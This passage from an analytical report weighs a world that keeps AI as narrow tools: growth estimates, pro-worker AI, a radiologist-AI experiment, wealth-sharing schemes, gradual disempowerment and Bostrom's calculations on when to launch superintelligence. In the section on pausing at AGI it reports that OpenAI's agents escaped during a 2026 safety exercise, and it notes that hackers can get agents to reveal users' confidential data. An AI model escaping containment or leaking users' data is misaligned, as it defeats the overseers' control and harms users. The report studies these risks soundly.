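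Both studies mostly tested tools that are now out of date. In the GitHub study, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and adding agents brought the gain to 30%. Bottlenecks do limit the gains, but they change over time. An AI that was as good at reviewing code as at writing it would remove one of them, and people in a tool-AI world would have to decide whether to allow that.

National statistics can't yet show how much richer such a world could become. Epoch AI calculates that they understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates in the country. But that income comes from selling chips, and it doesn't show how much more productive the chips make their buyers.

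### A range for a tool-AI world

The last column of the table shows how much of people's work AI would have to do at no cost within 25 years to reach each rate of growth, beyond the automation that already contributes to ordinary growth. These figures come from the bottleneck formula, assuming that average income would otherwise keep growing by 2% a year, that tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and that everyone whose work AI takes over finds other work.

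| Annual growth | Income after 25 years | Share of work AI would have to make free |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 times today's | None |
| 2.5% | 1.9 times | 12% |
| 4% | 2.7 times | 38% |
| 6% | 4.3 times | 62% |
| 10% | 10.8 times | 85% |
| 30% | 706 times | 99.8% |

Growth of 2.5 to 4% a year is a reasonable range for a rich country in a tool-AI world. The lower figure requires AI to raise output across the whole economy over 25 years by about half as much as it has already raised software releases. Growth could be even lower if AI's gains in other industries don't reach customers, as happened with some of the programmers' gains. The upper figure is slightly above the mainstream forecasts that Anthropic cites. It would require AI to achieve much more than it has in software, and to do so in hospitals, shops and building sites, where progress has been slower.

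Growth of 6% a year is possible. If substitution is easier than the table assumes, AI wouldn't have to make as much work free, and cheap specialised robots could do a lot of that work. But a country would also have to retrain people quickly and require little human approval. Explosive growth of 30% a year for 25 years would let people keep only one five-hundredth of today's work, leaving them almost no time to make decisions about an economy 700 times as large.

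These averages don't show who would receive the money, but the difference between 2% and 4% annual growth is large. After 25 years, an average income of $50,000 would grow to about $82,000 at 2% and $133,000 at 4%.

The range also assumes that people keep finding new tasks for AI. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their machines kept getting better at the old ones, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The estimate is rough, because they asked ChatGPT when businesses had automated each task, and it falls to 57% if substitution is harder than they assume. But it suggests that freezing AI's uses would do much more damage than reserving a few decisions for people. A tool-AI world that lasted 20 years and kept automating might give up little income compared with one that allowed AGI, if Jones and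 Tonetti are roughly right about the bottlenecks. If it lasted a century, it could give up most of the income that AGI would have made possible.

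## What would happen to work, income and political power?

An economy can grow by 4% a year without raising most people's pay if the owners of AI keep nearly all the gain. Economists on both the left and the right worry about what AI will do to jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement whose backers include 16 Nobel laureates, warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

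Forbidding superintelligence wouldn't remove this worry. Aguirre thinks AI agents would replace far fewer jobs outright if nobody built AGI, but he still expects "huge labor displacement" over a period of years.

### AI that makes skills more valuable

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson think a lot depends on the kinds of AI that companies choose to build. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

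Expertise pays well only if people need it and few have it. American school crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, although both work to prevent collisions. Almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three days, while a controller trains for years. A machine that let anyone direct aircraft would be good for airlines and passengers, but the controllers' pay would fall.

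Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first shows an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults. The third teaches trained mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet, so they gain without taking work from anyone else.

The same reasoning gives five kinds of technology.

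| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | An electric cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Improves a machine they already use | A faster cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Takes over a task | A robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do an expert's task | A clip-on meter for blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
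| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks, which somebody has to plan and install | Rises |

Acemoglu and colleagues call only technology that creates new kinds of work unambiguously pro-worker. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But since 1980 much of the new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which did little to help the factory and office workers who had lost their jobs to automation.

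Acemoglu and colleagues' real examples are less clear than their imaginary ones. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has an AI assistant that suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports. Engineers reportedly finish these reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to raise wages but have no data on whether it does, and they admit it may also expose experienced technicians to more competition.

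In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans complains that he still doesn't know what the term means after reading a paper about it. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) argues that technology's effect on jobs depends on millions of business decisions that nobody in Washington can plan. These are good objections to a law that permits only pro-worker AI, because a regulator would have to predict a tool's effect on wages before anyone had used it.

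These objections are weaker against policies that change what companies find profitable. *Acemoglu: AI Won't Quickly Replace Most Jobs* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, summarises a July 2026 essay in which Acemoglu proposes taxing labour and capital at the same rate, so that companies don't replace workers merely to save tax. He would also subsidise demonstration projects, tax digital advertising and set up a market for high-quality data.

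Acemoglu thinks there is time for this, because he expects AI to take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years. He points out that the Dragon speech-recognition program was 95% accurate in 1997, yet consumers got little from the technology for two decades. His estimate is close to the 4.6% in his 2024 paper, although AI has improved very much since then.

If AI improves faster than he expects, new tasks will help workers only while people do them better than machines. A tool-AI world has an advantage here, because a company would have to build a narrow system for each new task, and people would do the work until it was ready.

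### Do people do better with a tool?

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool that helps experts doesn't have to be nearly as reliable as one that replaces them. A stethoscope is useful to a doctor even though it can't diagnose anything.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that makes this harder to assume. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's estimate of the chance of each problem, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared their answers with the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

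The AI by itself was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. The radiologists did have useful information that the AI lacked, since seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. But most of them could also have learned from the AI. An ideal reasoner who combined the AI's predictions with a radiologist's judgement would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

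The radiologists' estimates moved noticeably towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. They did better when the AI gave a patient a very low probability of having a problem, but worse when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes behind this. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions only about a quarter of the weight they should have. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and a faint shadow raises the odds of illness to two to one, a 67% chance. If the AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, it adds nothing. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will put the odds at four to one, an 80% chance. Giving the AI too little weight reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

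The researchers then calculated who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists actually behave. In most cases the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who couldn't see the AI's answer. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI alone would decide almost every case. Even if it cost far more, radiologists would be involved in only about half the cases.

In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, David Autor and Google's James Manyika (2025) blame the design of the tool, which was built to read scans like a radiologist but couldn't discuss a disagreement with one. The doctor could only accept its answer or overrule it. Autor and Manyika overstate the result when they say accuracy declined, because the experiment found no significant change on average. A tool that explained itself might do better, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test one.

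Autor and Manyika prefer tools that keep the expert doing the work. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze, and the autopilot handed control back to pilots who had little recent practice at flying by hand. They stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and it crashed. By contrast, a head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight, keeps the pilot flying throughout. Airlines have found that pilots with these displays damage fewer tails and tyres than automatic landing systems do.

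The Swedish breast-screening trial had better results than the X-ray experiment, perhaps because it also used AI to set how many radiologists read each scan. A person with an AI tool does not automatically do better than either alone, and the results depend on how people divide the work between the two.

In a tool-AI world, a law that made a doctor approve every diagnosis could leave patients worse off than one that let AI handle the easy cases by itself. Aguirre's test would allow AI to handle those cases alone, because the system is narrow. But radiologists who saw only the hard cases might find it difficult to keep their skills sharp, and they would lose much of their advantage over the AI if developers gave it the clinical history as well.

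### Four ways to share the money

If their skills lose value, people will need another claim on what AI produces. Aguirre expects some form of universal basic income or assets to be necessary, and *Keep the Future Human* also discusses several ways to spread wealth and bargaining power.

A capital fund would make everyone a part-owner of the AI industry. The government would tax AI companies, invest some of the money in their shares and pay the dividends to the public. The main weakness is that the payments could be small. If AI companies made $1 trillion a year in profit and paid it all to shareholders, an American fund that owned a fifth of the shares could pay each of about 340 million Americans roughly $590 a year. To pay everyone $10,000 a year, the fund would need $3.4 trillion a year in dividends. Dividends could be much larger if AI companies became extremely profitable, but that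 is less likely in a world that restricts AI. The fund would also give every voter a financial reason to support loosening the restrictions.

Paying for training data would treat the people whose writing, pictures and expertise train AI as suppliers. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White argue that AI companies already collect the information needed to set the payments, in answer to the usual objection that nobody can tell what one article is worth. Companies choose how much of each kind of data to train a model on, which suggests how to divide the money among sources. They also use scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data, which suggest how large the total should be. Organisations like those that collect royalties for musicians could distribute the money.

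These measurements work better for large collections of data than for individual authors, so the organisations would still need a rule for dividing each collection's share. The payments might also be tiny. If AI companies split $100 billion a year equally among a billion people, each would get $100, which would be little help to a translator who had lost their career.

Public AI development would give people an alternative to the big companies' products. A government, a nonprofit or a body with very wide ownership would build AI under a charter to serve the public. If a government builds it, the main danger is political. Aguirre warns that governments could use AI to keep themselves in power. A nonprofit would avoid some of this danger but might not attract enough users to matter. Aguirre gives the example of Mozilla, which makes a good web browser, though most people use Google's or Apple's.

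Aguirre's loyal assistants, bound to their users as lawyers are to clients, could read a tenancy agreement or argue with an insurance company, which would help people who now face large organisations alone. However well they negotiated, though, they couldn't get much for someone who has nothing to sell. Their duty to users would also be hard to enforce. If an assistant recommended a slightly worse insurance policy because the assistant's maker earned a commission, the customer might never find out. A loyal assistant could also be tricked. Weyl and colleagues note that hackers can get today's agents to reveal their users' confidential information.

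### Would governments still need their citizens?

All these proposals need a government that wants to help people with little economic power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments might stop wanting to help them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. Kulveit and colleagues say pay has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, though Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share of national income fell from 58% to 52% between 1981 and 2016.

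If AI did the work, governments and companies would no longer need people's labor. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Young people would stop learning skills they expected AI to replace, which would make these people easier to replace. The companies that gained from these changes could spend their money on changing laws and public opinion.

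People might stay comfortable while losing their influence. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford to live. All of this could happen without any AI system rebelling, so Kulveit and colleagues think making each system obey its designers won't prevent it. They fear the loss of influence would be permanent and could end in extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

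*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A tool-AI world would interrupt that progress, which weakens some steps of the argument more than others.

| Step | Does it hold if AI remains a tool? |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Yes, since this is already true |
| AI makes institutions need people less | Partly, depending on how much work AI takes over |
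| Competition forces companies to let AI make the decisions | Much less, if the law binds every company and inspectors can enforce it |
| AI serves harmful incentives more effectively | Yes, since a casino could use a narrow tool to find likely addicts |
| Economic power turns into political power | Yes, since rich owners can lobby without any help from an agent |
| Humanity loses control for good | Probably not, since somebody would still be directing the tools |

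The second step depends on how rich the tool-AI world becomes, because the richer it is, the less its institutions would need most of its people. By the estimates given earlier, growth of 4% a year for 25 years would require AI to take over about 38% of today's work. Employers would still need people for the rest, and those people could still go on strike. Growth of 10% a year over the same period would leave people only 15% of today's work.

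Tool AI helps most at the last step, but it protects humanity as a whole better than it protects most people. Even dictators have always needed thousands of police officers, clerks and soldiers, some of whom might refuse an order. With good enough tools, a few officials could do the work of many of these people. The system would still be under meaningful human control, but only by those few officials.

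### Surveillance and ownership

Surveillance doesn't need AGI, since systems that only recognise faces or only match phone records are narrow. Weyl and colleagues say that AI gives everyone a personal "Sherlock Holmes" that can turn scattered traces of somebody's life into a detailed profile very cheaply. The same tools make it cheaper for governments to monitor people and easier to centralise control.

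India's Aadhaar scheme shows how useful and how harmful such a system can be without superintelligence. It identifies more than 1.3 billion people by fingerprints and other physical features. Together with related payment and document systems, it helped hundreds of millions of people get access to financial services. But some people lost food rations or pensions when the scheme failed to recognise them, and these failures harmed low-caste, tribal and migrant communities most.

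Governments could limit the harm. Weyl and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique for proving a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. They also point to Taiwan, where citizens have used a program called Pol.is to find proposals that opposing groups both support. Both tools depend on a government's willingness to use them, and one that wants to watch its citizens probably won't choose software that prevents it.

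Ownership is a harder problem for advocates of tool AI, because the rules they propose could make it worse. If only licensed companies may run powerful models, fewer companies will run them, and Acemoglu already blames a concentrated market for keeping out newcomers with better ideas. Aguirre, who would restrict downloadable models for safety, doubts that they would spread power much anyway, because Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate after decades of free operating systems.

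Weyl and colleagues describe how the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for every customer. This may encourage people who want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI, but it also means that a hospital abroad could suddenly lose a model it relies on.

### A good life, with or without a job

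Many supporters of tool AI want more than safety and money. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, for example, also promises stronger families and self-government. Acemoglu wants AI to contribute to human flourishing. He fears the alternative is people's "material, social and spiritual impoverishment", according to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026).

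There is evidence that losing work does more harm than losing pay alone. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that link job losses, especially when many happen in one place, to early deaths, broken families and drug abuse. But the people in these studies lost their income and status while others kept theirs, so the findings may not apply well to a society where few people needed a job and everyone had enough to live on.

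A reply to Acemoglu in Boston Review suggests separating income from work for some people and helping them find purpose elsewhere. It notes that 15 million people in the United Kingdom actively volunteer, about half the number with paid jobs. This shows that people will work without wages, but volunteers do things that somebody needs. Some of them might stop volunteering at a food bank if a machine could run it better.

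In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world where machines can do everything better than people, perhaps even bringing up children. He thinks life there could still be very good. People could enjoy themselves, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. They would also still have some purposes they couldn't hand to a machine, such as honouring a family tradition in person.

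If Bostrom is right that people don't need useful work to live well, one of the arguments for never building superintelligence is weaker. The argument about power is hardly affected, because people who contribute nothing to the economy still depend on whoever controls it.

Bostrom's conclusion also doesn't apply easily to a tool-AI world, which would be much less abundant. Some people there would have very important work, such as choosing which diseases to study or deciding whether to approve a drug, but there may not be many such jobs. A translator who lost her work to a narrow system might have neither an important decision to make nor the abundance he describes, and $590 a year would not pay for much leisure.

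## What would be lost by never building superintelligence?

The abundance that Bostrom describes in *Deep Utopia* depends on superintelligence, which a tool-AI world would forbid. Superintelligence might also let people live for many centuries. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much risk such long lives would justify. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and finds that they should often accept a substantial chance that superintelligence kills them all.

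### The 97% limit

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease. Refusing to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient who refuses surgery for severe heart disease will probably die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless something changes.

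His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without it. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would still have accidents, but they would live another 1,400 years on average.

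If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. A launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone would pass this test, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would agree to it.

The answer depends on how long people would live in each case. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for four pairs of assumptions. The last column uses Bostrom's formula for people who value later years less, with a discount rate of 3% a year.

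| Years left without superintelligence | Years left with it | Highest acceptable risk | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 44% |
| 80 | 1,400 | 94% | 28% |
| 40 | 120 | 67% | 30% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 15% |

In the second row, narrow AI medicine doubles people's remaining time to 80 years, which is more than anyone can promise. This lowers the limit by only three percentage points, because 80 years is still very little compared with 1,400. Lowering the limit to 10% would require tools that extend people's remaining time to 1,260 years.

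For someone who is 30 now, the third row roughly matches Amodei's guess that lifespans could reach 150. In the fourth row, superintelligence cures some diseases but doesn't stop ageing. The 97% therefore comes mostly from the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing, which nobody can test in advance.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as this year, and 1,400 years are worth only 1.8 times as much as 40. Better medicine without superintelligence then matters much more, and lowers the limit from 44% to 28%.

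The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit on acceptable risk would be 77%. But the other nine-tenths would have risked their lives for no benefit, so most people would have good reason to refuse. The earlier worries about who would own powerful AI apply here too.

Bostrom treats failure as death for everyone, though he notes that a hostile superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would make a higher chance of failure tolerable. Some readers replied that the survivors could be kept in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death.

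### How long to wait

In a second model, people can wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Each year of waiting reduces the risk of disaster, but about 2.5% of people die and lose their chance of a very long life. They should launch when the two effects balance:

*rp* = *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*) − *m*<sub>1</sub>

Here *p* is the current risk of disaster and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub>, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year. Solving for *p* gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

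*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk has fallen to 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes a little over nine years. The next table gives the best wait in years for a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Bostrom's basic model | With 3% discounting | With 80 years left instead of 40 | With both |
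|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 29 | 0 | 80 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 11.3 | 15.3 | 17.4 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the basic model, people should wait longest to launch superintelligence when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, the launch soon becomes fairly safe. If it is very slow, a year's delay lowers the risk by only half a percentage point while 2.5% of people die, so they should launch immediately and accept a 50% chance of extinction.

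The waits of 29 and 80 years suggest that even people who care only about themselves could want a long restriction. However, these results depend on the assumption that life after a successful launch would be longer but no better. If it were twice as good, both waits would fall to zero.

People would also disagree about when to launch. If the risk fell by 10% a year and there were no discounting, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose.

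In a section called "Shifting mortality rates", he considers what would happen if people lived longer without superintelligence. If they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence and face less risk of death than ten years carry today. The last 45 years would add only as much risk as four and a half years do now.

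This is the most encouraging part of the paper for supporters of tool AI, because specialised AI could develop the treatment. But Bostrom doubts it will arrive soon, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks AI just short of AGI is more likely to raise death rates at first than to lower them, for example by making biological weapons easier to build.

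One reader complained that Bostrom models eight schedules of safety progress but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. Another thought he had set up a false choice between superintelligence and hardly any progress. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. He also thought AI might speed up such advances before it reached superintelligence, which he saw as another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

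A late pause is also the best option in his most detailed model. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

A tool-AI world would stop well before AGI. Bostrom is probably right that researchers would learn more from a real AGI than from its predecessors. But his plan to pause and study AGI once it exists works only if developers can contain the system during that time and are willing to wait even if a competitor is only months behind. OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise in 2026, so pausing at that stage may not be safe either.

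### Consent and other people's preferences

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the paper in *Full speed ahead!*, although he counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his views on AI. He has three main objections.

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doesn't insist that every person on Earth agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they risk everyone's lives. They might struggle to get it, since most Americans in the polls described earlier said superintelligence shouldn't be built until scientists agree that it's safe.

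Häggström, who cares about future generations, also objects that Bostrom leaves them out. And he thinks Bostrom measures people's well-being but neglects most of what they want. He expects that ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would question your sanity before naming even 1%. He isn't willing to override their wishes for a gamble with a 95% chance of killing them, even if one could argue that they are confused about their own interests.

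Bostrom answered similar objections from other readers when he posted the paper online. He said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also argued that governments already act more as if they cared about present citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

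On consent, he said that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but that somebody can still calculate the odds to inform it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who should decide. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a company that launches superintelligence risks the lives of people who have refused, while a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own.

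A ban also binds people who oppose it. Someone with a fatal disease might gladly accept the risk of building superintelligence, and a majority vote against it would remove that person's last hope. Häggström's rule lets such people vote on the decision but not veto it, which seems right because superintelligence might kill everyone else.

Bostrom's reply about preferences is less complete. He noted that the paper covers people's concern for their relatives. Parents may want a later launch for their children's sake, but adult children may want an earlier one for their parents, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. He conceded that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had put aside and might never write.

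That omission matters because even a modest concern for future people changes the result. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of nine, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Readers also worried that others would quote the surgery comparison as though it settled the matter. Häggström thinks the paper's narrow assumptions let Bostrom disown its conclusions too easily. Bostrom accepted that people might misuse the paper. In it, he lists many ways a pause could go right or wrong and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

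### Ten million years of delay

More than 20 years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had considered what follows if every future life counts as much as a present one. The local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and he supposed that each could support about 10<sup>10</sup> people. The supercluster could then support about 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time, so each second's delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

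Bostrom concluded from this that people who want to maximise total well-being should make reducing the risk of extinction "priority number one, two, three and four", even though the argument seems to favour the greatest possible haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percentage point of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing the risk by a single point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

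The expansion of the universe hardly changes this. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that galaxies move beyond our reach every year, but he estimates the annual loss at only about one part in five billion of what humanity could achieve. By that figure, waiting 20 years would lose one part in 250 million, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than that.

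Bostrom's two papers are more consistent than they look, because most of the difference between the 2003 essay's main conclusion and the 2026 paper comes from whose lives he counts. In the essay, he also says that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, so that people alive today survive to enjoy the benefits.

However, losing those galaxies is probably the smallest downside of waiting. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity while we wait, and a successful superintelligence might prevent both. Suppose that such dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that superintelligence would remove them. If the risk from superintelligence again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who care about the whole future should wait about 38 years, until the risk is just under 1%.

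They should therefore wait about four times as long as people who care only about themselves, but not forever. With a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, humanity would probably be gone within 700 years. A tool-AI world might lower that risk, for instance by developing vaccines quickly and making software secure. If it cut the risk to one in a million per year, the best wait would be about a century.

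Even this assumes that research keeps making superintelligence safer. If that progress stopped while a 5% chance of disaster remained, a society that had made itself very safe might reasonably refuse the risk, provided it believed that life without superintelligence would be at least 95% as good as life with it over the whole future.

### When a ban is no longer a delay

The ten-million-year figure supports a long wait but not a permanent ban. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk covers extinction and any other outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Ord, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity*, similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By these definitions, people could all survive in comfort and still suffer an existential catastrophe.

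It isn't obvious that a tool-AI world would be an existential catastrophe. Ord gives three kinds of permanent loss: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a dystopia "with little or no value". A free and prosperous society that had cured many diseases would have a good deal of value, even if it had turned down something better. Under Bostrom's definition, the answer would depend on how drastic the loss was.

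The loss depends partly on what counts as a life. Bostrom calculated that if computers could run simulated people, each second of delay in colonizing space would lose about 10<sup>29</sup> lives, some ten thousand trillion times his estimate for biological people. Anyone who counts simulated lives equally with biological ones would think that a purely biological future had wasted almost everything. Others may doubt that simulated people would have experiences, or that a larger population makes the future better.

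Neither estimate requires superintelligence directly. People with good tools might build starships without it, although it could take them much longer. If they did, a tool-AI world could still contain 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. Never building superintelligence would be most damaging if some essential step, such as preventing every future war, proved too hard for people with tools.

A ban intended to be permanent would not necessarily cause a permanent loss, since a later legislature could repeal it. It would destroy humanity's potential only if it lasted until people could no longer reverse it, perhaps because they had died out.

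Bostrom describes two ways a temporary ban might last indefinitely. First, people often want to put off a frightening step when its date arrives, even if they agreed to it earlier. He compares them to a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter the cold water a minute later. Second, the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with good reasons of their own to wait a few more decades. By the time they grew old and changed their minds, younger people would have replaced them.

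He thinks competition would normally prevent this, because somebody would eventually go ahead. The danger is greatest under a strict worldwide ban, which leaves nobody free to continue, and after a political campaign that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. Many supporters of a tool-AI world want a worldwide ban.

### Keeping the option open

By Aguirre's option-value argument, people who wait to build superintelligence lose only time, since they can end the wait later but couldn't undo a loss of control. In *Keep the Future Human*, he allows for going further after strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue", and says that the option remains ours.

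The argument is strong if the option really does stay open. A simple example shows how much depends on this. Score a successful superintelligence at 100, a permanent tool-AI world at 10 and extinction at 0. Launching today with a 30% risk is worth 70 points. Suppose that waiting would reduce the risk to 5%, and that there is then a chance *k* that people lift the ban. Ignoring the cost of delay, waiting is worth

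95*k* + 10(1 − *k*)

This exceeds 70 only if *k* is above about 71%. If a tool-AI world is worth 50 points, *k* only needs to be above 44%. If it is worth more than 70, waiting is better even if people never lift the ban. Whether the option survives therefore matters less when life with tools is better.

The example also shows why supporters of a temporary ban should care how it ends. A law that sets out what evidence would lift the ban, who would judge that evidence and when the next review is due would raise *k* more than a vague promise to reconsider. Such a law could also lower the risk of a premature launch, because developers would know which tests they had to pass.

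Waiting has another advantage, since people may learn that superintelligence can't be made safe. If Aguirre is right that nobody will ever control it, people who gave up the option of building it would lose only the hope of its benefits, though they might still think they had lost something enormous. Nobody can tell how much people would lose from a permanent ban without knowing whether safe superintelligence is possible, and a ban that stopped all research on the subject could prevent them from ever finding out.

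Aguirre's asymmetry holds for humanity, which can wait and still launch superintelligence later, but not for many people alive today. A 75-year-old would probably not survive a 30-year wait, so for that person waiting is as irreversible as launching. At today's death rate, about 1.9 billion people would die in those 30 years.

### Could smarter people build it safely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on superintelligence with no end date, but they don't think it is impossible to make safe. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose one possible route, which is to use biotechnology to produce people somewhat more intelligent than Einstein. Those people could then work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are safe for people.

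Yudkowsky and Soares don't think researchers today can tell a real solution from one that merely seems convincing. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who often believed they were close to making gold. They hope more intelligent people would notice their own wishful thinking and expect a plan to work only when it would.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced people to an AI that solves alignment for us, because the people would have ordinary human brains and emotions. An AI clever enough to solve the problem might already be dangerous, and nobody would know how to check its answer. This is a good reason to trust people more than machines, though exceptionally intelligent people have also done terrible things. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the group might seize power, and would choose visibly altruistic people, increase their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed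 institution.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) defends human intelligence amplification with a reversal test. Few people think humanity would be safer if everyone became less intelligent, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. So more intelligence should probably make humanity safer.

That argument is less convincing if intelligence helps people build dangerous things sooner than it helps them agree on how to use those things. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, the same writer thinks it would be largely infeasible, and ethically very difficult, to restrict intelligence amplification to a few chosen people. If so, some enhanced people might work for whoever wanted to break the ban on superintelligence.

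The plan would also be slow. If scientists chose or altered the genes of embryos, the new researchers would need about 20 years to grow up before starting work. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to need years or decades after that, and say the plan can't succeed during a race to build superintelligence. So the plan would depend on a ban lasting perhaps 40 years, during which about 2.5 billion people would die at today's rate.

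Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are very unsure the plan would work, and they want people to investigate other routes too. They also think AI built specifically for biotechnology might speed the plan up, so people in a tool-AI world could pursue it without breaking that world's rules. Even a modest chance of success would make such a world more attractive to people who care about the distant future, because its tools could one day help people build superintelligence safely.

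## Would AI tools remain tools?

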